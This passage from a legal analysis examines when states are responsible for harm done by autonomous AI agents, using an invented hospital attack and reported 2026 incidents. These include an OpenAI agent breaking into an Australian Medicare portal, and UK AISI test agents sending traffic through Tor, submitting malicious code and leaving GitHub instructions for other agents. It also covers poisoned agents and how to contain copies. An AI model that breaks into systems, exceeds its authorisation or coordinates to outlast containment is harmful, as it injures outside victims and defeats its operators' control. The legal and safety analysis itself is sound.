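But the Court was interpreting environmental law, and the Commission limited its articles on prevention to activities that risk harm through their physical consequences. An attack that kills patients comes much closer to fitting that limit than one that only disrupts billing. Costa Rica would extend the duty to non-physical harm caused through computers. That would be a sensible development, since a hospital may suffer as much from lost data as from a fire, but one government's position does not establish a customary rule. B should plead this duty as an alternative, especially if the attack injured people.

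### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether the Corfu Channel principle binds them in cyberspace. The 2015 United Nations report said states "should not" knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, and presented this as a voluntary norm. The Tallinn Manual's experts thought a binding rule already existed. The table sets out what some governments have said since then.

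| State or body | Is the duty binding in cyberspace? | What must the host have known? |
|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | It knew or should have known |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | It was or should have been aware |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | It knew or should have known |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Yes, though it accepts that views diverge | It was or should reasonably have been aware |
| Denmark (2023) | Yes | It "knowingly" allowed the use |
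| China (2021) | Its text says that no state "shall" allow such use | It "knowingly" allowed the use |
| Australia (2020) | Its text says that a state "should" act, though CCDCOE counts it as a supporter | It was aware |
| Canada (2022) | Its text says "should" and "is expected to" | It had knowledge |
| Israel (2020), New Zealand (2020) and the United Kingdom (2021) | Not established as a binding rule | Not settled, since they accept only a voluntary norm |
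| United States (2021) | Not established, even as a general duty outside cyberspace | The same |

CCDCOE also lists Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as supporters.

The sceptics differ in their reasons and in how far they go. The United Kingdom, which won the *Corfu Channel* case, argued in 2021 that states' description of the expectation as non-binding showed there was not yet enough practice for a specific customary rule on cyber activities. New Zealand was not yet convinced that such a rule had formed. Israel thought that states had been cooperating voluntarily, without believing that the law required it. The United States went further and said it had not found the practice and legal conviction to support due diligence as a general obligation under international law, in cyberspace or elsewhere. Coco and de Souza Dias also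 count Argentina among the sceptics.

Canada's position is harder to classify. It repeats the Corfu Channel formula but uses "should" instead of the language of obligation, and then describes in some detail what a state "is expected to" do. CCDCOE places Canada with the states that treat the duty as voluntary.

Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the debate has wrongly looked for a special rule called "cyber due diligence". They say international law applies to computers by default, so existing duties to protect other states also apply unless states have agreed on an exception. They find a patchwork of such duties, including the Corfu Channel principle, the duty to prevent transboundary harm, and obligations under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Jensen and Watts, whom they cite, see advantages in a cyber duty of due diligence but are cautious about its legal basis. They ask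 in the title of their article whether it would be a "Gentle Civilizer or Crude Destabilizer". Such a duty could be destabilizing because each new breach gives an injured state another ground for countermeasures.

Unlike Chircop, these scholars treat a failure of due diligence as a separate wrong, not as a ground of attribution.

The argument that general law applies by default seems better than the British one. A server is on a state's territory, just as the mines were in Albania's waters, and the Court did not limit its principle to the sea. States can also agree on a voluntary norm without repealing an existing obligation. But these points do not address the American objection, which is to the general obligation itself. A government with this view could say that *Corfu Channel* concerned a failure to warn ships of mortal danger, and that the Court also relied on principles of humanity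 and maritime freedom.

Supporters of the duty probably have their strongest case in attacks on hospitals. During the pandemic, more than 130 scholars and practitioners signed a statement saying that states already have obligations to prevent malicious cyber operations against the healthcare sector from their territory. The European Union called on every country to exercise due diligence against such operations. Neither statement is a treaty, and no international court is known to have applied the duty to a cyber attack. B's case would therefore be much stronger if A had publicly accepted the duty before the dispute began, as Austria has.

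### The OpenAI agent in Australia

An intrusion in 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove what a host state knew. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website belonging to the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent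 had reached patient records.

OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It told Australia 30 days later, on 10 September (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate first so that it could give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

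Suppose Australia wanted to bring a claim against the United States and could show that the agent had run on American servers, which these accounts do not establish. It would still have no basis for attributing the intrusion to the United States. Cory Alpert notes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered it. Australia would have to argue that the United States failed to exercise due diligence, and that argument would depend on what American officials knew.

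The dates above show only what OpenAI knew. A private company's knowledge, like its conduct, does not automatically count as the state's. The press accounts give no date on which any American official learned of the intrusion. Without evidence that someone in government knew about it, Australia would have to prove that someone in government should have known.

That would be difficult for 18 June itself. Nobody expects the United States to monitor every research run at a private company. The incidents that made such behaviour widely known also came to light afterwards. Van Benthem's post on EJIL: Talk! mentions OpenAI agents that compromised the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and others that hijacked a German website in the spring, though that hijacking became public only in September.

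By August the general risk was easier to see. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials warned that month about autonomous agents possibly breaking into government systems unintentionally. Such a warning may be relevant to the duty to prevent transboundary harm, which depends on foreseeable risk. It does not show that anybody knew about the Australian portal, and it came too late to prevent the intrusion.

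Australia might also ask what American agencies had learned from their own networks. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents accessed public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Smalley and Greig add that agents tried and failed to breach the Education Department's website over the summer. If an agency had traced such an attempt to OpenAI before 18 June, Australia could argue that the United States had reason to ask what else the company's agents were doing. But OpenAI did not disclose this activity until 25 September, and the accounts do not report that any agency noticed it earlier.

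Suppose instead that OpenAI had told an American agency in August, and the agency had told no one until September. The intrusion was over by August, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access, so there was nothing left to stop. But the portal was still vulnerable, and a warning could have helped Australia fix it. Austria considers informing the injured state the least a host state must do. Albania also failed to warn, though in that case a warning would have saved lives.

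The claim would be weak even with better evidence of knowledge. The known harm was small, and the United States does not accept that the duty exists. Australia's published position would not help it, because it requires a state to be "aware" of an internationally wrongful act and says only that the state "should" respond. Albanese directed his complaints at OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

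The incident also shows that a state can benefit from ignorance under this duty. Stone points out that AI companies hold almost all the evidence of what their agents have done. A government that does not require them to report incidents will usually know nothing, and so can truthfully deny knowledge. If American law had required OpenAI to report the intrusion within a day of discovering it, the US government would have known in August and might have owed Australia a warning. A constructive knowledge test helps only a little if courts ask what the state could have noticed by itself. The duty to prevent harm addresses the problem better, because failing to require reports could itself be a failure of due diligence, at least now that such incidents are public knowledge.

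### When State A knew

In the tenant and intruder variants of the invented case, B can rely on this duty without finding out who started the agent. The servers are on A's territory and under its control, and the harm to the hospital is serious. If A accepts that the duty binds it, the main dispute will be about when A knew. The notice at hour 20, which included server addresses and logs, gave A at least enough information to check its own machines. The table shows how additional invented facts could change that time.

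| Additional fact | When A knew or should have known |
|---|---|
| A had no sign of trouble before B's notice | Hour 20 |
| The ministry's security software raised an alert at hour 6, and nobody read it | Arguably hour 6 |
| Another state had complained a week earlier that the same tenant's agent had attacked a clinic | Possibly hour 0, if A did not look into the complaint |
| A newspaper had reported that AI agents sometimes break into hospitals | Still hour 20, though the report may support a claim that A failed to prevent a foreseeable risk |
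| B sent its notice to a general inbox, and A's staff first read it at hour 56 | A will say hour 56; B will say hour 20 |

The last dispute is realistic. OpenAI sent its warning to an address that the Australian agency keeps for security tips from the public, and staff did not begin to deal with it for almost 36 hours. If A's staff took as long, they would read B's notice at hour 56 and disconnect the servers four hours later, which A could present as a prompt response. B has the better argument if A had published the address for urgent security reports, because a state that invites such reports should read them. If B had a direct number for A's emergency response team and did not use it, a tribunal might excuse part of A's delay.

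In the ministry variant, if B proves that the ministry's staff ran the agent, A can hardly deny knowing that the agent was running. A might still deny that it knew before hour 20 that the agent had entered a hospital.

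## The duty to shut down or contain the system

State B's notice at hour 20 settles most of the argument about what State A knew. The two states will then argue about what A did in the forty hours before it disconnected the servers.

Governments disagree less about whether a state must act once notified than about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace at all. In the national positions collected by CCDCOE, even the United States, which accepts no general duty, says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It does not explain the basis for that "must". New Zealand would limit any binding duty to activity that a state actually knows about, and to reasonable steps within its capacity. Once A has checked B's server addresses and logs, it has that knowledge. Few governments will then be willing to defend A if it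 has read the notice and done nothing.

### Due diligence and cessation

If somebody else runs the agent, A has to act because of due diligence, which requires reasonable efforts but not success.

If A's own ministry runs the agent, a stricter rule applies. Under Article 30 of the ILC Articles, a state responsible for a continuing wrongful act must stop it (the duty of cessation). The United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition* cites a 1991 arbitral tribunal's statement that the rule's customary status "is not in doubt".

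The tribunal in the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration held that a state can be ordered to cease a wrongful act only if the act is continuing and the rule it violates is still in force. New Zealand wanted France to return two French agents to the island of Hao, where France had agreed to keep them for three years. The tribunal found that the three years had run out, so there was nothing left to cease. That reasoning would not apply to a system that violates another state's sovereignty, because the duty to respect sovereignty does not expire.

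According to the commentary in Crawford, a continuing wrongful act lasts as long as the conduct continues and remains contrary to the obligation. Article 14 distinguishes this from a completed act whose effects continue. If the agent is still moving through the hospital's network at hour 50, the intrusion is continuing. If it encrypted the files at hour 2 and then stopped, the locked files are an effect of a completed act, and B would have to seek reparation for them.

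In the ministry variant, A therefore has to end the intrusion as soon as it becomes unlawful, whether or not B has complained. Saying that it tried is not enough. A also cannot argue that switching off the agent would burden A more than it would benefit B, because cessation, unlike restitution, has no proportionality limit.

In the tenant and intruder variants, A does nothing wrong until it fails to act in reasonable time. That failure is also a continuing wrongful act, and Article 30 applies to it because the article covers omissions. A state ceases an omission by starting to do what it should have done, so Article 30 requires A to make reasonable efforts to shut down or contain the system, but not to succeed.

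State A also cannot leave the agent running after hour 24 and simply accept that it will owe compensation. Under the United Nations' *Article 29. Continued duty of performance*, a state that has breached an obligation must still perform it.

### The steps in order

No treaty lists what a host state must do about a harmful agent. The steps below are in roughly the order a competent response team would follow. Their legal basis is inferred from the general rules and from governments' published positions.

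| Step | If somebody else runs the agent | If the ministry runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the notice | Due diligence | Cessation, since A must find the agent to stop it |
| Isolate the machines | Due diligence, and cessation once A is late | Cessation |
| Stop the process | Due diligence if isolation has not ended the harm; otherwise good practice | Cessation, on the same condition |
| Revoke credentials | Due diligence if the agent or a copy could still use them | Cessation, on the same condition |
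| Preserve logs | Mainly good practice | Mainly good practice |
| Warn the injured state | Due diligence on Austria's view; Italy sees no general duty | The same |
| Look for copies elsewhere | Due diligence, for A's territory and the machines it controls | Cessation, wherever the copies run |
| Report back | Mainly good practice | Good practice, and possibly part of a guarantee under Article 30 |

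Some checking is reasonable, because a hostile government could forge a notice to make a ministry switch off its own services. The check should be quick and narrow. A has to confirm that the traffic in B's logs came from A's machines, which it can do by comparing the addresses and times with its own records. It does not need to know who started the agent.

In Austria's ransomware example, the host state breaches its duty by refusing to check. The example is easier than many real disputes because Austria assumes that the host already knows about the hackers. But Austria's general rule also covers a state that should know, so it can apply to a government that chooses to remain ignorant by refusing to open detailed logs.

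The Netherlands says that if it is attacked from servers in another country, it may ask that country to shut them down, even if no one has established that a state is responsible. Isolation means cutting the machines' network connections while leaving the power on. The host state can restore the connections if the notice turns out to be wrong, so it should not wait for certainty before isolating them.

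Stopping the process ends the program. If the isolated machines can no longer reach the hospital, the team can copy their memory before stopping the process. Revoking credentials is more urgent, because an agent with valid keys to a cloud account may be able to continue from another machine after the ministry has unplugged its own.

Preserving logs has some legal support, although no government in CCDCOE's collection presents it as a separate duty. Switzerland says a host must help to intercept and trace an incident. Estonia's examples of what a host might do include investigating and sharing relevant data. A host that wipes its servers before saving the logs can do very little of this.

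Governments disagree about whether the host state must warn the injured state. Austria regards informing the injured state as the minimum, and Costa Rica gives it as an example of diligent behaviour. The Czech Republic says only that due diligence "might" include a duty to inform. Italy thinks the host should share relevant information but says it has no general international obligation to do so.

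B already knows about the attack, but A's logs may contain information that B lacks, for example that the agent holds passwords for a second hospital. Albania was held responsible for failing to warn the British ships, which suggests that the host must give a warning at least when it knows of a danger to life.

A also has to consider whether the agent has spread to other machines. To keep running for weeks without supervision, an agent needs computers, money or stolen accounts to obtain them, and a way for its copies to communicate. Containment may involve cutting off all of these, and no single measure is likely to be reliable. Even if the agent is far from capable of running that long unsupervised, A can check whether it has rented servers, opened accounts or installed itself on neighbouring machines.

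Finally, A should tell B what it found, what it did and when. In the ministry variant, this may also help A provide the assurances and guarantees of non-repetition that Article 30 requires "if circumstances so require".

### Capacity, speed and cost

Austria compares a host state's conduct with what an average "good government" that takes its obligations seriously and acts in good faith would do in light of the risks. That standard is objective, but Austria also takes the state's capacity into account. The African Union requires only measures that are feasible with the state's capacity and available means. It would also consider the state's technical, institutional and financial resources when deciding whether the state should have known about the operation.

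Canada's similar allowance ends once the state is aware of the attack, which seems right. A poor country may have no team able to notice an unusual agent, but somebody there can usually disconnect a server if told which one.

Limited capacity may also oblige a state to accept help. Estonia mentions accepting assistance as a possible measure, and the African Union emphasises cooperation between national computer emergency teams. Lack of expertise is a poor excuse if A cannot understand B's logs but refuses B's offer to explain them.

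The seriousness of the harm matters too. Norway says the measures should be proportional to the risk, and Ireland considers the host's capacity, the seriousness of the operation and how much the host knows. If B notified A that an agent was slowing down a museum's website, A could probably wait until the next working day to act, but an attack on a hospital would justify responding immediately, even at night.

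Israel reasonably objects to borrowing too much from environmental law. It argues that a state usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. That is a good reason to expect less of a state whose territory contains thousands of private servers, but it doesn't apply when a government ministry owns the server room.

AI agents also make slow procedures harder to justify. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes systems that can repeatedly find weaknesses, write attack code and run it. If a ministry needs three signatures and a morning meeting to disconnect a server, the agent may attack several more networks in the meantime.

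Austria accepts that new technology can change the standard of care, and official advice on good practice has already changed. On 12 November 2026, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises organisations to give agents short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, test their emergency shutdown procedures, and ensure that operators can isolate systems. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is technical advice for test environments, so it creates no international obligation and does not cover agents in everyday use. But a government that has given its own agencies this advice would find it awkward to argue that nobody could have been expected to prepare a shutdown procedure.

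### How the UK institute contained its agents

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of how quickly a prepared government body can act. On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The test team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project.

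Staff stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all the runs using automated scans and expert analysis.

What the agents had left on the internet remained there after the runs ended. One agent had posted public messages on the software platform GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and had included instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. The institute worked with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users the model had contacted, and it contacted other affected parties itself. A host that looks only for running copies of an agent could miss such material.

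A one-hour deadline would be harsh for an ordinary ministry but is more reasonable for the institute, which employs specialists, was testing its own agents on its own machines, and has not suggested that stopping them interrupted any public service. Its response also looks slower when measured from the agents' first unsanctioned action, on 25 July. The institute acknowledges that general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

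AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and the institute resumed most testing that week. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published later that month, adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

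If the agents had breached an obligation owed to another state, the United Kingdom could have offered these controls as a guarantee of non-repetition. The *LaGrand* case provides some precedent for accepting such an offer. The United States had breached its duty of consular notification towards German nationals. According to the United Nations, the International Court of Justice held that the American commitment to carry out specific measures met Germany's request for a general assurance.

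### When shutting down is difficult

Suppose the servers also run State A's ambulance dispatch. Cutting them off might kill people in A, and no sensible standard of due diligence would require A to do that. But A can often take a narrower step, such as blocking traffic from the servers to the hospital, allowing connections only to ambulance stations, or moving the dispatch system to other machines before isolating the originals. A should also tell B what it cannot yet do, so that B can block the servers' addresses itself.

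In the ministry variant, A still has to stop the agent, though the ambulance service may affect how it does so. A's planning also matters, because a government that let a commercial tenant run an experimental agent on the machines that dispatch ambulances helped to create the dilemma.

The agent may have copied itself to State C before A disconnected anything. A cannot simply break into computers in C to stop the copy, because that might violate C's sovereignty. A should warn B and C, give them the addresses and technical traces, and revoke any of its own credentials that the copy is using. Once C knows about the copy, it has its own duty to act if it is bound by due diligence. In the tenant and intruder variants, A is probably not in breach if it has taken these steps, even if the copy continues to harm the hospital. In the ministry variant, the copy's attack is still the result of A's conduct,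 and A has to keep trying to end it unless it has a recognised excuse, such as impossibility.

A may argue that only the foreign developer can disable the agent. Sometimes only the developer can disable the model, but it is less often the only one who can cut off the agent's access to the hospital. If the agent program runs on the ministry's servers and sends requests to a model abroad, isolating the servers cuts the program off from both the model and the hospital. If the model itself runs on the ministry's servers, the developer may have no access to it. A needs the developer's help when the agent has moved to machines that A does not control but still depends on the developer's model. Due diligence would then require A to contact the developer promptly and identify the account the agent uses.

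Developers can sometimes withdraw a model from all their customers. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that an American export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models in 2026, which in practice disabled them for all customers. This suggests that the developer's home government may also be worth contacting, although the directive was unrelated to any host's request for help. A cannot order the shutdown itself, so its duty is to ask quickly and give the developer enough information to act.

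Shutting down may also destroy evidence, especially if staff turn off the power and lose the contents of the machines' memory. Isolation usually avoids this problem, unless the agent will erase its files when it loses its connection. A might then reasonably spend a few minutes copying the memory first, but not a day. Patients should not have to wait while staff collect evidence, because the duty to stop serious harm has a much firmer legal basis than the duty to preserve logs.

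### Human rights and monitoring

A state may not violate human rights in order to contain an agent. Austria says that due diligence does not excuse infringing them, and the Czech Republic says the host's methods must comply with its human rights obligations. Disconnecting one server will seldom raise a serious problem, but disconnecting a whole city or reading every customer's messages to look for copies of the agent could. A should begin with the machines and accounts identified in the logs, and widen the search only if it finds a reason to.

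Domestic law may delay a shutdown or containment. If the agent is in a private data centre, officials may need a court order to enter it or to inspect a customer's files. Estonia treats a state's legal capacities as relevant, so taking a few hours to obtain an order could be reasonable. A state that has no procedure for obtaining one is in a weaker position. Once a state is responsible for a continuing breach, Article 32 of the ILC Articles prevents it from using domestic law to justify failing to end the breach. In the tenant variant, the ministry is also the landlord, and a sensible rental contract would let it suspend a tenant that is attacking a hospital.

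Norway, like several other governments that accept due diligence, rejects a general duty to monitor networks. But it says a state is more likely to be at fault for missing publicly known and easily detected malware than for missing something sophisticated and new. Once A has received credible notice, it can't rely much on the absence of a general monitoring duty, because B is asking it to inspect particular servers at particular times.

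### Hours 20 to 60

In the invented case, A had everything it needed to act on B's notice. The table shows what a reasonable government might have done in response.

| Hour | Reasonable response | Position if A has not yet isolated the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The duty officer passes the notice to the ministry's security team | No failure to act yet |
| 21–22 | The team matches B's logs with the ministry's own traffic records | No failure yet, if somebody is checking |
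| 23 | An official approves isolation | A needs a good reason for any further delay |
| 24 | Staff cut the connections and warn B about anything new in the logs | A's failure to act begins |
| 24–60 | Staff preserve the logs, revoke credentials, look for copies and report to B | The failure continues, and B loses another €28 million |
| 60 | | A disconnects the servers and ends this failure, but must still look for copies |

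The last column applies to the tenant and intruder variants. In the ministry variant, the intrusion was A's own act at hour 0, so A gets no four-hour period to react. Hour 24 then matters only for B's fallback claim that A failed to stop the agent.

No government in CCDCOE's collection sets a deadline in hours. Switzerland comes closest by requiring a host to close any loopholes "immediately". Hour 24 is the latest reasonable moment because, on the assumed facts, A could have isolated the servers by then, and nothing in those facts justifies waiting longer. The ministry owned the machines and B had identified them. Between hours 24 and 60, B lost an average of almost €780,000 an hour, probably far more than A would have lost by taking a few servers offline.

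B could argue for an earlier time, perhaps hour 21 or 22, if A had a round-the-clock response team and had practised this kind of shutdown, especially as the UK institute needed only an hour. A could argue for a later time if B's notice had named only a city or an internet provider, because A would first have had to find the servers. A small state with no night staff might reasonably have needed until hour 30. If the machines also ran ambulance dispatch, A might have had to block the hospital's addresses by hour 24 but could have taken longer to disconnect everything.

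A could have isolated the servers at hour 24 even if, as it may say, it spent the next 36 hours identifying the intruders, consulting the foreign developer or waiting for a minister's approval.

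## Excuses based on loss of control, and responsibility shared with others

Even if State B proves attribution and breach, State A may have an excuse. The ILC Articles list six, under the heading "circumstances precluding wrongfulness". A government that says it lost control of an AI agent would mainly rely on force majeure (Article 23) or necessity (Article 25).

The commentary in Crawford describes these excuses as "a shield rather than a sword". They protect a state from responsibility only while the circumstances last. The obligation stays in force, and the state must comply again as soon as it can. A state that relies on an excuse has to prove it, partly because often only that state knows the facts.

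The excuses matter most in the ministry variant. In the tenant and intruder variants, A has to make only reasonable efforts, so it does not need an excuse if it could not have stopped the agent.

### Force majeure

Article 23 excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to perform its obligation. According to the commentary in the United Nations edition, an irresistible force is one that the state could not avoid or oppose by its own means. An agent that a technician can stop by unplugging a cable hardly meets that definition. State A would have a stronger argument that the break-in was an unforeseen event, meaning one that was neither foreseen nor of an easily foreseeable kind.

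The standard example of force majeure is a state aircraft that a storm forces into another country's airspace. A could fairly argue that the ministry's choice to start the agent does not defeat the excuse, because the state in this example also chose to fly the aircraft. But the storm came from outside, whereas the agent was the ministry's own equipment and was choosing how to complete a task, as such systems are meant to do.

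The Commission's 1980 draft required an unforeseen "external" event. The final text omits the word "external", so A can at least argue that a hidden fault in its own system qualifies. The draft also excused a state that could not have known that its conduct broke the rule, but the final text omits that excuse. If A says only that it did not know what the agent was doing, it has not shown that compliance was impossible.

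Tribunals interpret impossibility strictly. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, France flew one of the two French agents, Major Mafart, from Hao to Paris in December 1987 for medical treatment without New Zealand's consent. It told New Zealand that this was a case of force majeure. In 1990 the tribunal rejected that excuse because the test was "absolute and material impossibility", which increased difficulty or burden does not satisfy.

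A majority of the tribunal excused Mafart's removal on the separate ground of distress, which covers an official who has no other reasonable way to save lives in their care. But France was still responsible for not sending him back once the medical reasons ended. The tribunal refused to excuse the removal of the second agent, Captain Prieur, who was pregnant and whose father was dying.

A's position after hour 24 is worse than France's. A may have needed a minister's signature or advice from a foreign developer, but these only slowed disconnection. A had the power to disconnect the servers all along, and finally used it at hour 60. Even if the break-in at hour 0 was force majeure, the excuse ended when A could isolate the machines.

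### Contributing to the situation or accepting the risk

A state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct played a substantial role in causing the situation, whether or not other factors contributed. It can still use the excuse if it acted in good faith and contributed unwittingly, through something that only hindsight shows to be a mistake.

Loss of control does not excuse carelessness. In 1906 the crew of a French warship, practising with rifles, killed an American naval officer as his ship entered the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United States accepted that the death was an accident but obtained reparation, arguing that the officers in charge should have stopped the firing when the American ship came into line. A ministry that tests an agent on a network connected to the internet has a similar duty to watch for harm the agent could do to outside systems.

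Force majeure is also unavailable to a state that has assumed the risk of the situation. Under the commentary, the state must have assumed that risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Starting a risky agent is therefore probably not enough, but promising B that A's agents would never leave A's networks might be.

An internal memo in which the ministry accepts the risk of an escape would defeat the defence, because it would prove that the ministry had foreseen the escape. This holds even though the memo is not directed at B either.

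### Necessity and essential services

Suppose State A could have disconnected the servers but says that doing so would have shut down its own ambulance dispatch. A is claiming necessity, since it had a choice. Distress probably does not apply, because it protects people in the care of the official who acts and does not extend to general emergencies.

A state can plead necessity under Article 25 only if breaking the obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation excludes the plea.

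The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, arguing that the project endangered the environment and Budapest's drinking water.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest, but held that serious scientific uncertainty and "mere apprehension" were not enough to establish a peril. Hungary could also have put gravel into the river to counter erosion and treated river water for Budapest to drink, and it did not matter that these options would have cost more. The Court also held that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation.

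A would face similar difficulties:

- It would need evidence from the time that disconnection threatened the ambulance service, such as a record of which systems depended on the servers. A general fear of disruption would not do.
- It would have to show that narrower steps, such as blocking the hospital's addresses, were impossible and not just expensive.
- Its interest in dispatching ambulances would have to outweigh B's interest in running a hospital. This might be possible if the agent was only disrupting the hospital's billing, but not if it was disabling intensive care.
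- B would argue that A contributed substantially to the problem by allowing the agent onto those machines.

The plea of necessity could also excuse only the delay in disconnecting, because breaking into the hospital did not protect anyone in A. Even a successful plea may not spare A from paying compensation, since Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for material loss. Hungary conceded that necessity would not have freed it from compensating its partner.

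### A dangerous behaviour the developer concealed or missed

A may say that the developer sold it an agent with a hidden tendency to break into outside systems. This excuse is most convincing if the developer knew about the tendency and lied, the ministry tested the agent competently, and the agent behaved well in the tests. The break-in might then count as unforeseen, and A's trust in the developer might count as a good-faith mistake.

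If the developer simply missed the behaviour, the court will ask why A missed it too. Under Boutin's view of a buyer's duty to test, a ministry that relied on a sales presentation would struggle to answer.

Even a competent test does not prove that A could not have complied. A also has to explain why it could not have limited the damage from an undetected fault, for example by letting the agent connect only to approved addresses. If that ordinary precaution would have kept the agent out of the hospital, the ministry's network design was part of the cause.

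### A poisoned or hijacked agent

If intruders took over the ministry's agent and directed it at the hospital, A's best argument is that the attack was not its act. The intruders were the operators, and Article 7 does not help B because the intruders were not officials exceeding their powers. If A can prove the hijack, the case becomes the intruder variant. A would need force majeure only if that argument failed.

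A is more exposed if somebody poisoned the agent's training data but the ministry started the agent and gave it a task, because the ministry was still the operator. A therefore needs an excuse, and it has some support from claims commissions, which often refused to hold governments responsible for damage by rebels because the attacks had been unforeseeable. A secret and novel method of poisoning might qualify if A's security was sound. A single late software update would not necessarily defeat the excuse, but leaving a factory password on the server for two years probably would.

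If State C did the poisoning, A might say that C coerced it, but sabotage is a better description. Under Article 18, a state that coerces another into an act is responsible for that act, and the coerced state will usually have an excuse. The commentary in Crawford defines coercion as conduct that forces the other state's will and leaves it no effective choice but to comply. A government that does not know that someone has corrupted its agent is not complying with anything. B may still have a direct claim against C for the attack C caused.

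Neither hijacking nor poisoning excuses what A did after B's notice. A could cut off a corrupted agent as easily as a faulty one.

### Behaviour that nobody had seen before

Foreseeability can matter in deciding whether there was a breach, but force majeure has a separate foreseeability test, under which the event must not be "of an easily foreseeable kind". A therefore cannot succeed merely by showing that no agent had ever attacked this type of hospital by this method. The relevant kind of event is probably an agent breaking into an outside system while pursuing its task.

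Early in 2026, a government might have persuaded a tribunal that such an event was unforeseen. By October, after the incidents in Australia and at the UK AI Security Institute had become public, this would have been very difficult. A government that bought its agent in 2025 cannot rely only on what it knew then, because it chose to keep running the agent after those incidents were reported.

Both incidents involved agents running without some of the usual safeguards, so A could argue that a ministry using an ordinary commercial agent with its safeguards on could have learned little from them about its own risk. This argument is reasonable, but it probably shows only that a break-in was less likely, not that it was unforeseeable. It would be more convincing if A had given the agent office work on a network with no known route to the internet.

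If the institute's agents had breached an obligation, the United Kingdom probably could not rely on force majeure, because the institute's design choices helped enable the behaviour and its staff could stop the agents quickly.

### Helping another state

Another state may also be responsible. Suppose State C's intelligence service runs the agent on servers it rents from A's ministry. Under Article 16, A is responsible for aiding C if A knew the circumstances that made C's conduct wrongful, and if the attack would also have been wrongful if carried out by A. Under the commentary, A must also have intended to facilitate the attack, and its help must have contributed significantly, though it need not have been essential.

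A state that provides aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it, so renting servers to C is not enough to make a state responsible for C's misuse of them. The closest older examples involve airfields. After American aircraft bombed Tripoli in 1986, Libya said that the United Kingdom was partly responsible because it had let the aircraft use British bases. The United Kingdom did not deny helping, but argued that the raid was lawful self-defence, in which case there was no wrongful act to assist.

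Boutin applies Article 16 to military AI, using the example of a state that supplies an ally with AI-generated targets for the ally to verify. She thinks the supplier can become responsible if it learns that the ally repeatedly attacks without proper human approval. She bases this on knowledge alone, whereas the commentary also requires intent. A court might infer intent if the supplier continues after repeated warnings, but not from one unexplained mistake.

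Article 16 covers only help given to another state. If A knowingly helps a private tenant, B must rely on the attribution rules or due diligence. B may also have trouble bringing an Article 16 claim before the International Court of Justice, which will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. B can still make the accusation through diplomatic channels.

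### The developer's home state

If a company in State D developed the agent, B might claim that D should have regulated the company. Boutin argues that states must regulate private AI developers within their jurisdiction so that the developers' technology does not lead to human rights violations. The standard is reasonable diligence, and a state cannot avoid it just because a company operates in many countries.

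This argument is stronger for people in D than for patients in B, because most of the human rights duties she cites protect people within the regulating state's own jurisdiction. B would probably also need to rely on the broader duty to prevent transboundary harm, whose application to software is uncertain. Boutin suggests that the Arms Trade Treaty may cover exports of AI that can be used in weapons systems, but that would rarely include a general-purpose agent sold for office work.

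If D's government knew that the company's agents kept breaking into foreign systems and required neither tests nor incident reports, B would have a serious argument against D. But D's failure would not excuse A, and B could pursue both states.

### Dividing the loss

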